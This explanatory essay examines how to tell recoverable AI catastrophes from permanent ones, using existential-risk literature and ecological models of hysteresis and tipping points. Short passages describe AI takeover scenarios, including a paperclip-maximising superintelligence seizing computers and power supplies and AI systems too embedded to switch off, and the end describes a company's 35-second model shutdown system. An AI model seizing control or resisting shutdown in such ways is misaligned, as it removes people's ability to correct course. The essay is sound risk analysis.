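# Telling recoverable AI catastrophes apart from irreversible ones

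## What it means to recover from an AI catastrophe

Artificial intelligence could contribute to many kinds of disaster, from power grid failures to the seizure of a government. These disasters differ in how likely they are and how much harm they would do, and also in whether the affected society could afterwards repair the damage and change course. A society that keeps this ability can learn from its failure. If it loses the ability, it may stay in a bad condition long after the original cause has gone, and its only real protection against this is to prevent the loss.

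The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a society keeps that ability. Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and the epidemic kills one person in ten worldwide, or more than 800 million people. The survivors still have farmland, engineers, libraries and courts, and they can outlaw the tools that made the pathogen possible. Rebuilding might take decades, but nothing in this scenario prevents it.

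*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a different case, in which a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. Life becomes grim, and a resistance movement forms. People expect to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, but only its inner circle knows that powerful AI technology will keep it in power permanently. Humanity could not recover from such a takeover even if it killed few people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the more general point that a large, healthy population could permanently lose its influence over the future, while the survivors of a catastrophe that caused an enormous number of deaths could still have a workable way to recover.

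### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and lock-in

Catastrophe here means severe harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, whether or not anyone can repair it. Existential catastrophe is a narrower term. Sienicki and Sienicki report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts a shorter definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, Ord gives the examples of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

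Greaves compares several ways of making the idea exact. One uses expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Let V₀ be the expected value of the future before an event, V₁ the expected value after it, and Vₓ the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe when

V₀ − V₁ > α(V₀ − Vₓ),

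where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. The chance of recovery enters through V₁. If recovery would restore everything of value, and failure to recover would be as bad as extinction, then the inequality holds whenever the chance of recovery is below 1 − α. With α at 90%, that is a chance of less than one in ten.

The result depends on whose probabilities go into the sum. The people living under the secret dictatorship may have good reason to think recovery is likely, even though its real chance is close to zero. Greaves therefore considers using objective chances, which depend on what the regime can actually do. On that reading, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and people who later discover that the regime is permanent are only learning about a catastrophe that has already happened. In practice, though, people could not be certain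 shortly after the takeover that it was permanent, so they would have to act on estimates that could be far too high or too low.

Lock-in is a broader term than existential catastrophe. It means that some feature of society, good or bad, is very likely to persist for a very long time. A lasting ban on slavery would be a lock-in, and so would the dictatorship in Greaves's example. Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) could make lock-in much easier to achieve.

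### What has to come back

Recovery can mean a return to the old condition, or it can mean that people regain the power to correct their course. The two often come together after an ordinary disaster, so the difference is easy to overlook. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that societies can recover from a collapse without recreating present institutions or technologies, so long as they can preserve or regain the capacities that a viable future needs. Survivors of an epidemic who built quite different states and industries would have recovered by this standard. But a dictatorship might restore hospitals, wages and electricity to their previous level while nobody outside the inner circle could change how it ruled.

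Recoverability, then, is whether a society can still reach an acceptable condition and regain the power to correct its course, within a stated time and with bearable losses. People will disagree about what is acceptable, and no definition will settle that. A faction that gains from a new order, for example, may call it a recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that any judgement about lost influence depends on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

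People may also have a formal power to correct course that they can't use in practice. When they delegate tasks or decisions to AI systems, they usually keep a formal right to take them back. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to the machines, and still find it very hard to switch the system off because nothing else can do the work. If enough institutions reached that position, the result could be gradual disempowerment, in which people lose effective influence over the institutions that shape their lives without any single disaster. People can delegate most decisions to machines and still be in charge, provided they can challenge the results and replace the arrangement.

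### How long is permanent?

Nobody can observe permanence, because strictly it means forever. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore point out that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. A claim of permanence needs a reason why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Where the evidence covers only a limited period, they recommend reporting only that the society failed to recover by a given date.

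Environmental scientists face the same difficulty. In a review titled *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) found that some researchers use "irreversible" categorically, for a final end, while others use it relative to a time span or area of interest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used a relative definition in its fifth assessment. It calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes significantly longer than the disturbance took, as quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014). For example, Greenland's ice would take far longer to regrow than it is taking to disappear, and regrowth would require temperatures below those of pre-industrial times,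 according to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023). The ice could return, but too slowly to help anyone now living near a coast.

The IPCC's comparison of speeds carries over to societies only in part. If a profession lost a skill in five years and needed twenty to train a new generation, recovery would take four times as long as the loss. The change would probably count as irreversible on the climate definition, yet the profession could recover fully within one working life. The definition also refers to natural processes, whereas a society's recovery depends largely on what people decide to do, and therefore on what it would cost. For adaptation to climate change, the IPCC's *Annex I* (2023) distinguishes hard limits, where no action can avoid an intolerable risk, from soft limits, where options may exist but are not currently available. By analogy, a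 country that could run its hospitals without AI only after ten years of retraining and at ruinous expense has met a soft limit. Its position could be called irreversible only because of the time and money required, and the label could stop being accurate if either changed.

A useful claim about permanence specifies a time period. A loss may outlast a government but be repairable within a lifetime, or it may outlast everyone now alive without lasting forever.

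### Sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe

An AI catastrophe could rule out recovery either suddenly or gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls these the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual illustration is an imagined superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, whose goal is to make paperclips. It takes control of computers, then of factories and power supplies, and each gain makes it harder for anyone to intervene. An accumulative catastrophe starts with smaller disruptions from many AI systems. Each disruption damages only some institutions, but the damage interacts and weakens society's resilience, until an event that a more resilient society would have survived causes a collapse.

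Kasirzadeh's example of the accumulative route is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

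The story makes it possible to imagine a global breakdown, but it is less clear whether the breakdown would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the worldwide spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains how a local failure could reach everyone, but not why the survivors could not rebuild. COVID-19 is also an awkward example, since most of the trade and travel it interrupted resumed within a few years. Kasirzadeh also compares the moment of collapse to a glass shattering under pressure. A glass shatters suddenly and cannot be repaired, but sudden damage to a society, such as a bank run, is often reversible, and permanent damage, such as the loss of a language, can happen slowly.

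Bales reaches a similar worry through the idea of a "polycrisis". The argument is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, that these will interact to do much more damage than the sum of each alone, and that the total could be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. One of these harms may be manageable by itself. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and the service survived it. Bales claims only that the combined outcome is plausible enough to deserve study. He also assumes a fairly favourable world, in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to engage with, and no AI agent pursues a goal as insatiably as the paperclip maker. People in that world start with the time and power to respond. A polycrisis would become permanent only if the harms used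 up one or the other, and how they would do so is the least developed part of the argument.

Sienicki and Sienicki make that missing step their main test. Their paper, dated 8 October 2026, is a failure-mode analysis: it traces how a process could lead to disaster and which barriers could interrupt it. They recognise three permanent outcomes, namely human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. In their view neither the severity of a disaster, nor its length, nor a temporary loss of control shows that society has reached any of them. They give no estimate of how likely each outcome is, but they do show how the probabilities fit together:

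P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe).

Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once a catastrophe has happened. The last term, which is easy to forget, covers a population that loses its influence through gradual institutional change without any collapse. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in a collapse, so it doesn't include this case.

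Q can mislead when read alone. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, with 8 percentage points recoverable and 2 unrecoverable, so Q is 80%. A new safety measure then cuts each to 1 point. Q drops to 50%, which looks like a loss of resilience, even though the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe has halved.

### Four questions about the way back

Ecologists have terms for describing whether a system recovers from a disturbance, and a carton of milk on a tray can illustrate them. The carton's state is its condition at a given time, here the angle at which it leans. If someone nudges it lightly, it rocks back upright, so upright is a stable state, meaning one the system returns to after a small disturbance. Lying on its side is another stable state. The basin of attraction of the upright state is the set of all angles from which the carton rocks back upright.

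When the tray is tilted, its slope is the driver, the outside pressure that changes how the system behaves. If the carton can lean 20 degrees on a level tray before it falls, it can lean only 5 degrees further on a tray that slopes by 15 degrees, provided it does not slip. The carton looks as steady as before, but a much smaller nudge will now knock it over. At a slope of 20 degrees it falls without a nudge, and levelling the tray afterwards does not stand it up again.

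For a society, the state might be how much skill a profession has, and the driver might be the capability and use of AI. Whether societies have stable states in this sense is something that only evidence can settle. Even so, the comparison breaks the vague question "could we recover?" into four that are easier to answer:

1. Does an acceptable stable state still exist?
2. Can the driver be reduced far enough?
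3. Can it be reduced soon enough?
4. Is anyone left who is able and willing to do it?

If the answer to any of the four questions is "no", recovery is impossible over the period in question. In Greaves's dictatorship, a free society could presumably still sustain itself if it came about, and the AI that supports the regime runs on machines that could be turned off. But the answer to the fourth question is "no", because the people able to turn them off benefit from leaving them on. The answer is also "no" for extinction, because nobody is left to act. After the epidemic, all four answers could be "yes" despite the terrible losses, though Sienicki and Sienicki warn that survivors may have equipment, experts and knowledge but lack the coordination to combine them.

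Heavy dependence on AI raises the second question. An organisation that cannot work without a system may be able to reduce its use a little, but never enough for its staff to cope alone. A good remedy can also come too late, because shutting a system down prevents further harm but does not undo what people and other systems have already done with its output. Less obviously, correcting the cause of a failure may not reverse the failure. Levelling the tray just before the carton tips over keeps the carton upright, but the same correction a second later leaves it on its side.

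## Alternative stable states and hysteresis

Before 1930, intensive fishing caused several fish populations in the North American Great Lakes to collapse. Crews then fished less, but the populations showed no sign of returning to their earlier size. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, used this history to argue that an ecosystem can have more than one condition in which it tends to stay.

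Slow growth might explain the missing sturgeon, which mature late, but it doesn't explain the lake herring and whitefish well. Pollution does not easily explain the herring's decline either, because their numbers fell in the early 1920s, before the water deteriorated most. Holling thought fishing had moved these populations from one basin of attraction into another, where they settled at a lower level. The evidence was rough, since much of it came from catch records, which Holling acknowledged exaggerate how sudden a decline is.

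Holling also distinguished stability from resilience. He defined stability as how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and resilience as how much disturbance it can absorb while the relationships within it persist. The spruce budworm, an insect of Canadian forests, is very rare in most years and then breaks out and kills most of the mature fir. Its numbers are very unstable, yet the insect, its predators and the trees have all persisted through six outbreaks since the early 1700s. The trout fishery of Lake Michigan looked much safer. It yielded around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, with no sign in the catches that the trout would be nearly extinct by the 1950s. Holling argued that fishing had worn down their resilience long before an invading parasite, the sea lamprey, set off the collapse.

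Critics disputed the first field examples, and for years ecologists could produce these shifts in models more easily than they could demonstrate them in nature. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) then brought together newer evidence from lakes, coral reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans. The shallow lake became the standard example.

### How a shallow lake stays murky

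Most shallow lakes probably had clear water and plenty of underwater plants before people disturbed them. When farms and towns add nutrients, the water at first changes little, because the plants help to keep it clear. They take up nutrients and hold the sediment in place. They also shelter water fleas, tiny animals that eat algae, from fish. Beyond a critical level of nutrients, this protection fails in steps, which Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes:

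1. The nutrients feed algae, which cloud the water.
2. The algae shade the lake bed, and the plants die for lack of light.
3. Waves and feeding fish stir up the bare sediment, which clouds the water further.
4. The water fleas have nowhere to hide, so fish eat most of them and the algae multiply.

Now suppose the local authorities cut nutrients to their level in the year before the collapse. The lake was clear at that level when it had plants. Without them, the same amount of nutrients produces murkier water, which may be too dark for plants to grow back. In that case, the authorities have to cut nutrients much further, until the water is clear enough for plants to return without the help of existing ones.

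This gap between the level that causes a shift and the lower level that undoes it is called hysteresis. Physicists coined the word for magnetised iron, according to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026). The iron's magnetisation flips at one field strength as an external magnetic field grows and at another as it shrinks. In a hypothetical example from *Kelp forests versus urchin barrens* (2024), grazing animals strip an area of its plants when there are five of them per square metre, but the plants return only when there is just one.

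Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is a real example of hysteresis. Its stoneworts, a group of underwater plants, disappeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. They came back in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they disappeared.

Lake managers can also restore clear water by changing the lake directly. If they remove most of the fish for a short time, water fleas recover and less sediment is stirred up, so plants get enough light to return. Scheffer and colleagues report that this "shock therapy" has cleared whole lakes permanently where nutrient levels were not too high. But Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) point out in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* that the Dutch lake Zwemlust began to turn murky again after six clear years following such a treatment.

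### The fold equation

A short equation reproduces this behaviour:

dx/dt = m + x − x³.

Here x is the state, such as how murky the lake is, and m is the driver, such as its nutrient supply. Both use scales centered on zero, so a negative m means a low supply. The left side, dx/dt, is the rate at which x changes. The term x is a positive feedback, meaning that a change in the state produces more change in the same direction. The term −x³ pushes x back toward zero and dominates when x is far from zero.

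The system is at rest when dx/dt is zero, which means m = x³ − x. On a graph with m on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical, the resting points form an S-shaped curve. Its lower arm, which represents clear water, rises to the right. The curve then folds back to the left as it climbs, and turns right again to form an upper arm, which represents murky water. Points on the lower and upper arms are stable, while those on the middle arm are unstable, because the smallest nudge sends the system away from them. The middle arm marks the border between the two basins of attraction.

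The curve m = x³ − x folds where m switches between rising and falling as x increases. Its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero at these points, so x is −1/√3 or 1/√3, about −0.577 or 0.577. The corresponding values of m are about 0.385 and −0.385.

| Driver m | Lower stable state | Border between basins | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | none | none |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
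| 0.4 | none | none | 1.16 |

Suppose the system starts in the lower state with m at zero, so x is −1. As m rises to 0.3, x rises only slightly, to −0.79, but its distance to the border shrinks from 1 to 0.45, so a shock less than half as large as before would be enough to cause a shift. When m passes 0.385, the lower state meets the border and both disappear. The system then undergoes a critical transition, moving to the only resting point left, at x = 2/√3, or about 1.15.

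Reducing m to 0.3 does not bring the system back, because the upper state still exists there, at 1.13, and it still exists when m is zero. The upper state disappears only when m falls below −0.385, and x then drops to about −1.15. The driver therefore has to fall by 0.77 from the level that caused the shift. A direct push can replace most of that reduction. With m at zero, moving x from 1 to just below 0 lets the system return to −1 by itself.

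In this equation m can always fall far enough, but real drivers have a floor, since a lake cannot receive less than zero nutrients. The model that Scheffer and colleagues use for lakes takes this into account:

dx/dt = a − bx + r xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ).

Here x is the amount of nutrients held in algae, a is the supply from outside, and b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients. The lake recycles nutrients internally at a maximum rate of r. Recycling reaches half that rate when x equals h, and p sets how abruptly it switches on. Suppose the outside supply stops completely, so a is zero. At x = h, recycling adds r/2 while losses remove bh. If r/2 is larger than bh, x rises from h, so a lake that starts above h can never fall below it. Cutting the outside supply would then not clear the water, and someone would have to change the lake itself.

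### Three patterns that are easy to mistake for hysteresis

A smooth threshold can look as abrupt as a fold. The state changes a great deal over a narrow range of the driver, but each level of the driver has only one stable state, so the change reverses at the level where it began. The two cases can be compared by changing the fold equation to dx/dt = m + kx − x³, where k is the net strength of the positive feedback. When k is 1, the two switching points are 0.77 apart. When k is 0.5, they are 0.27 apart, and when k is zero or below, there is no gap. Finding a positive feedback therefore doesn't show that a system has two stable states, because the feedback may be too weak. Even ecosystems of the same type can differ in this respect. Shallow lakes can have pronounced hysteresis, while deeper ones may respond smoothly.

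A sudden change in the driver can also produce a sudden change in the state. A new sewage pipe may turn a lake murky within a season even if the lake has only one stable state for each level of nutrients. If the town closes the pipe, such a lake returns to its earlier condition. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) contrasts this kind of shift with a fold, where a tiny change in conditions is enough to cause a sudden change in the state.

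A slow decline with a slow recovery is harder to tell apart from hysteresis. Holling noted that when towns on several lakes diverted their sewage, the water improved only gradually because nutrients had built up in the sediment. A plot of such a lake's state against its sewage input would follow different paths as the input rose and fell, just as in Lake Veluwe. Scheffer and Carpenter warn that some such pattern always appears unless the system responds much faster than the driver changes. The way to tell the two apart is to hold the driver steady and see whether the system keeps improving, which it would not do in a second stable state. This may take a long time. For example, some marine animals that colonise a surface all at once can keep other species out until they die of old age, and Scheffer and Carpenter would not count such a community as a stable state unless it renewed itself over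 further generations.

### Five criteria for a critical transition

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) lists five things observers should find before inferring a critical transition: an abrupt shift over time, a positive feedback that drives it, a gradual change in the driver, states that cluster into two or more groups, and hysteresis. Other kinds of regime shift meet only some of these criteria.

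| Kind of shift | Abrupt shift | Positive feedback | Gradual driver | Clustered states | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical transition | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Smooth threshold | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shift caused by a shock | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Step change in the driver | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Of the five criteria, only hysteresis distinguishes a critical transition from a smooth threshold. Meeting all five is still not proof, because O'Brien and colleagues hold that confirmation requires experiments or models. A system that fails the test may not recover either. A shock can push it into another stable state while the driver stays the same, and hysteresis can't be detected in data where the driver never changes. An AI-assisted coup might be such a shock, and could leave a country stuck without meeting the criteria.

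Social data could meet some of the criteria. Exam results, staffing records and regular surveys of trust would show an abrupt shift if there was one. Researchers could document a positive feedback, for example by finding that staff who rely on an AI system lose practice and then rely on it more. Measuring whether the feedback is strong enough to create alternative stable states would be much harder. A comparison of many hospitals might reveal two clusters, with most relying on AI either heavily or hardly at all. But the clusters could mean that some hospitals had bought the system and others had not, which is a difference in the driver. It is also doubtful that AI counts as a gradual driver, since companies release new models in steps while laws, prices and training change at the same time.

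Hysteresis is the hardest criterion to meet because researchers can observe it only after the driver has fallen. Phosphorus in Lake Veluwe rose and then fell over about three decades, but no society has yet adopted AI widely and then given most of it up. The first proper test for society as a whole could be a real emergency. Smaller cases could help, such as a firm that abandons an AI tool or loses it in a long outage, if researchers follow the firm long enough to tell a lasting loss from a slow recovery.

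### How common are alternative stable states?

By 2023, the evidence that ecosystems have alternative stable states was much weaker, even for lakes, than Scheffer and Carpenter had expected. In 2003 they thought it would be remarkable if ecosystems did not have such states. O'Brien and colleagues examined long records of algae and the tiny animals that eat them in nine lakes. They analysed the two groups separately, which gave 18 cases, and classified four as critical transitions. No lake had a critical transition in both groups, so one part of an ecosystem may undergo a critical transition while another responds differently.

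Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for alternative stable states in data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They simulated lakes with and without alternative stable states to see how the data would differ. If lakes have two states, averaging over several years should remove short-term noise and leave two distinct groups of lakes, whereas with one state it should make algae easier to predict from nutrients. The real lakes matched the simulations with one state. Phosphorus and nitrogen together explained 46% of the variation in algae in single-year data from all the lakes, and 84% in five-year averages.

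The contrast is smaller than those two figures suggest, because only 99 lakes had five years of data, and in those lakes a single year already explained 71%. The study also measured algae, not plants, and compared lakes with one another instead of following each one as its nutrients rose and fell. It therefore does not refute the Lake Veluwe record, but it does make it hard to argue that shallow lakes, which were supposed to be the best example, normally have two stable states.

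Wider surveys have found similar results. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, very few of which met strict criteria. They also cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change. It rarely detected thresholds, and most effects grew steadily with the pressure. However, its own simulations showed that fairly small amounts of random variation were enough to hide real thresholds, especially where these differed between ecosystems. Failing to find thresholds in pooled data is therefore weak evidence that a particular lake or forest has none.

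Strong individual cases continue to appear. *Positive feedbacks and alternative stable states in forest leaf types* (2024) reports that northern temperate forests tend to be either mainly evergreen or mainly deciduous, in a pattern that the environment alone cannot explain. In these forests, trees surrounded by their own leaf type grew 4–43% faster and had 14–17% higher survival rates, and new trees established themselves at four to seven times the rate. These feedbacks produced two stable states and hysteresis in simulations, but the hysteresis was not observed in real forests.

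Part of the dispute comes from differences in method. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* (2022) notes that many individual studies report thresholds but the synthesis across studies does not. It attributes the difference partly to the systems and scales that scientists choose and to whether they look for patterns or mechanisms. Both sides can be right if alternative stable states exist in some places but are uncommon overall. In that case, a claim that a society has them would need specific evidence, beyond the fact that societies are complex and full of feedbacks.

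Scheffer and Carpenter also discuss the burden of proof. Someone who wrongly assumes that a system has only one stable state may expect to reverse pollution easily and discover too late that this is impossible. The opposite error is harmful too, because it can lead people to give up a useful technology or abandon a lake that would have recovered. Uncertainty about how many stable states a system has justifies more caution where the possible loss is very large, but it does not make irreversibility more likely.

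### When people are part of the system

The fold equation treats the driver, m, as external to the system. Scheffer and Carpenter stress that the driver must either be independent of the system or change slowly compared with it. For example, the Earth's orbit affected the plants of the ancient Sahara without being affected by them. A profession's use of AI is different because members who lose skill may use AI more, which reduces their skill further. In that case AI use is part of the system's state, and the driver has to be something else, such as the capability or price of the available AI.

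A single hospital can treat those quantities as external because it cannot change what AI companies offer, but society as a whole influences them because its spending on AI funds better AI. The quantities may also change faster than skill does, whereas the analysis assumes they change more slowly. AI systems can improve noticeably within months, while a profession may take decades to replace its members. A graph of skill against AI capability could then show a wide gap between decline and recovery simply because skill lags behind.

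If the state and the driver affect each other, the system may never settle in either condition. Budworm outbreaks recur because the insects multiply quickly, destroy the foliage they feed on, and then have to wait while it slowly regrows. A society might likewise retreat from AI after each failure and return to relying on it heavily during each quiet period. That cycle could be very harmful without being permanent.

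Differences between people also affect whether a society has a single threshold. Krueger and colleagues describe a model of a bundle of fibres under load, in which each fibre that breaks passes its load to the rest. If all the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle without warning. If their strengths vary widely, damage builds up gradually and there is no single breaking point. They note that a well-known model of collective behaviour, in which each person acts once enough others have done so, has the same structure. A country's hospitals might therefore fail more abruptly if they all used one AI system than if they used many. A gradual national trend would not rule out hysteresis, though. Scheffer and Carpenter report that in models of varied landscapes, patches that shift at different times can make the overall change look smooth even though decline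 and recovery still follow different paths.

Finally, societies, unlike lakes, can react to forecasts about themselves. A published warning that doctors are losing essential skills might lead medical schools to restore training, which would prevent the predicted shift. A warning that a bank is close to failure can cause the run that destroys it. People can also change the curve, for example by passing a law that keeps a manual alternative available and so makes recovery possible at a higher level of AI use. Those who benefit from the new condition can make recovery harder by closing the training programmes or rewriting the law. The switching points in the equation are fixed at 0.385 and −0.385, but in a society their position depends partly on what people expect and on who has the power to act.

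## How long a crossing can be undone, and whether AI can be withdrawn in time

A system can leave a stable state even without a driver that rises slowly past a threshold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways for a system to "tip", or abruptly leave its stable state. To illustrate them, suppose that judges in an imaginary court system resign more often when the backlog of cases is long, and that each resignation lengthens the backlog for those who stay. People then start using AI to write lawsuits.

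- The driver passes a threshold: the number of lawsuits grows a little each year, until judges resign faster than the government can replace them.
- A shock throws the system out of its basin of attraction: a criminal group uses AI agents to file half a million false claims in a month. New lawsuits then return to their usual number, but the backlog is already so long that judges keep resigning.
- The driver changes faster than the system can follow: lawsuits double within two years, to a level that a larger court system could handle indefinitely. New judges need ten years of training, though, and the backlog drives out the existing ones before then.

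Tipping because of speed is the least intuitive, since no level of the driver is dangerous in itself. Ashwin and colleagues demonstrate it with the equation

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

where λ is the driver and μ is a positive constant. For any fixed λ, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ, and the border of its basin lies at x = −λ + √μ. These two points are always 2√μ apart, so no value of λ makes the stable state disappear. But raising λ moves the stable state, and the system has to follow it.

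If λ rises at a steady rate r, the system's position relative to its moving stable state depends on y = x + λ, which follows dy/dt = y² − μ + r. There is a resting point for y only if r is at most μ. With μ = 1 and r = 0.75, the system follows its stable state at a constant distance of 0.5. If r is above 1, the system keeps falling further behind, crosses the border and never returns.

Ashwin and colleagues also use a simpler model, in which a system's distance behind its stable state equals the speed at which that state moves multiplied by the system's recovery time. If the courts take five years to adjust to a change in workload, and the workload grows each year by 10% of their original capacity, they will end up short by about half of that capacity. Whether the courts then collapse depends on how large a shortfall the judges will tolerate.

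A remedy that works for one kind of tipping may not work for another. Limiting the number of lawsuits helps if the danger is crossing a threshold. It does little after the flood of false claims, because the number of new lawsuits has already returned to normal. The government would have to clear the backlog directly, perhaps with temporary judges. If the danger is that lawsuits increase too quickly, slower growth may be enough even if their number eventually reaches the same level, which is the strongest argument for slowing AI development without stopping it.

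Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, point out that real events commonly combine a slow approach to a threshold with a final shock. A court system that has coped with a slowly growing backlog for years might therefore collapse after a minor cyberattack, and people would mostly blame the attack.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

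A milk carton on a tray that is too steep takes a moment to fall, so leveling the tray quickly enough can still save it. Likewise, when a driver passes a threshold, the stable state disappears, but the system takes time to move away from where that state used to be. If the driver falls back soon enough, the stable state reappears and the system returns to it.

A simple equation describes what happens close to a threshold:

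dx/dt = x² + m(t).

While the driver m is below zero, the system has a stable state at x = −√(−m) and a border at x = √(−m). They meet and vanish when m reaches zero. If m then stayed above zero, x would grow without limit.

Suppose instead that the driver m rises above zero along a parabola, peaks at height a, and falls below zero a time T after it first crossed. If t is time measured from the peak, then m(t) = a − bt². The driver crosses zero at t = ±√(a/b), so T = 2√(a/b) and b = 4a/T².

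The line x = √b·t separates the systems that return from those that escape. Well before the peak it runs close to the stable state, and well after the peak it runs close to the border. On this line, x² and −bt² cancel, so the system moves at exactly the rate a, while the line itself rises at the rate √b. If a is smaller than √b, the system drops below the line and goes back to its stable state. If a is larger, the system gets ahead of the line and escapes. The condition for a return is therefore a < √b. Squaring both sides and replacing b with 4a/T² gives

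aT² < 4.

Doubling the time above the threshold means that the peak can be only a quarter as high.

| Time above the threshold (T) | Upper limit for the peak (a) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.0025 |

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derive the general rule d·R·T² ≤ 16. Here R is the height of the peak above the threshold, and d describes how the system recovers from small disturbances near the threshold. The value of d is the limit of the squared recovery rate divided by the driver's distance from the threshold, as that distance shrinks to zero. In the equation above, the recovery rate is 2√(−m) and the distance is −m, so d is 4 and the constant is 16/4 = 4.

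For the fold equation, dx/dt = m + x − x³, d is about 6.9 and the constant is about 2.3. The driver, m, could therefore rise from below the threshold of 0.385 to a peak of about 0.408, stay above the threshold for roughly ten units of time, and fall back without causing a lasting shift. Reversing the driver this quickly avoids hysteresis.

Ritchie and colleagues tested the rule on a simplified model of the Indian summer monsoon. The driver is the share of sunlight the region reflects, which air pollution can increase. That share is about 0.47 today, and in the model the monsoon shuts down if it stays above about 0.53. The monsoon survived about 30 years above the threshold when the peak exceeded it by 0.005, but only about 15 years when the peak exceeded it by 0.02. Quadrupling the excess therefore halved the time, as the rule predicts. They stress that the model is too simple for its exact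 figures to guide policy.

The rule also implies that faster systems leave less time to reverse a crossing. A system that does everything ten times as quickly has a d that is 100 times as large, which cuts the available time to a tenth. If a bank and a profession both had thresholds of this kind, there might be hours to correct a depositors' panic and years to correct the loss of a profession.

Random disturbances make a return less certain. Ritchie and colleagues show that such disturbances can tip a system even when its driver stays just below the threshold. Disturbances also replace the sharp boundary between safe and unsafe peaks in the driver with a gradual rise in the probability of tipping.

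These formulas can't yet provide a deadline for any society. Nobody has measured d for a court system or a profession, or knows whether either has a fold at all. The rule also assumes that the driver passes the threshold only slightly and changes smoothly, whereas companies release AI systems in steps. The trade-off between time and height might still carry over, including the requirement that the driver stop rising halfway through the available time. If it does, a society with ten years to get back below a threshold would have to stop the driver from rising within five.

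### Shifts that are too slow to notice

If the driver stays slightly above its threshold, the system can take a very long time to collapse. In the equation dx/dt = x² + m, with m fixed above zero, x takes about π/√m units of time to go from far below zero to far above it. That is 31 units when m is 0.01 and 314 when m is 0.0001. For most of this time x stays close to zero and barely changes, so an observer could easily think the old stable state still exists.

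Hughes and colleagues (2013) argue that many ecological regime shifts happen this way, especially over large regions. A smooth transition is easy to miss or deny, but a slow response also gives people "borrowed time" to return to safer conditions before the new state becomes established. In their view, the most important challenge is to persuade enough people to act during that time.

A slow decline leaves more time to withdraw AI, but it also makes the need to do so harder to see. In the court example, cases might take only slightly longer each year, and any single year's figures would look tolerable. A minister who proposed restricting AI-written lawsuits would be sure to face complaints now, while the collapse they hoped to prevent might be decades away, or might never come because the decline could stop at a somewhat lower level. Evidence about the mechanism behind the decline would help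 more than the trend alone. If judges are resigning faster than new ones qualify, and resignations are highest in the courts with the longest backlogs, there is reason to worry even while the courts still function.

### How fast a company can stop

Getting back below a threshold also requires a driver that people can turn down. The fastest way to do this with AI is to switch off a model that is still under its developer's control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. In research on the most advanced models, output also stops if Control Room itself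 fails.

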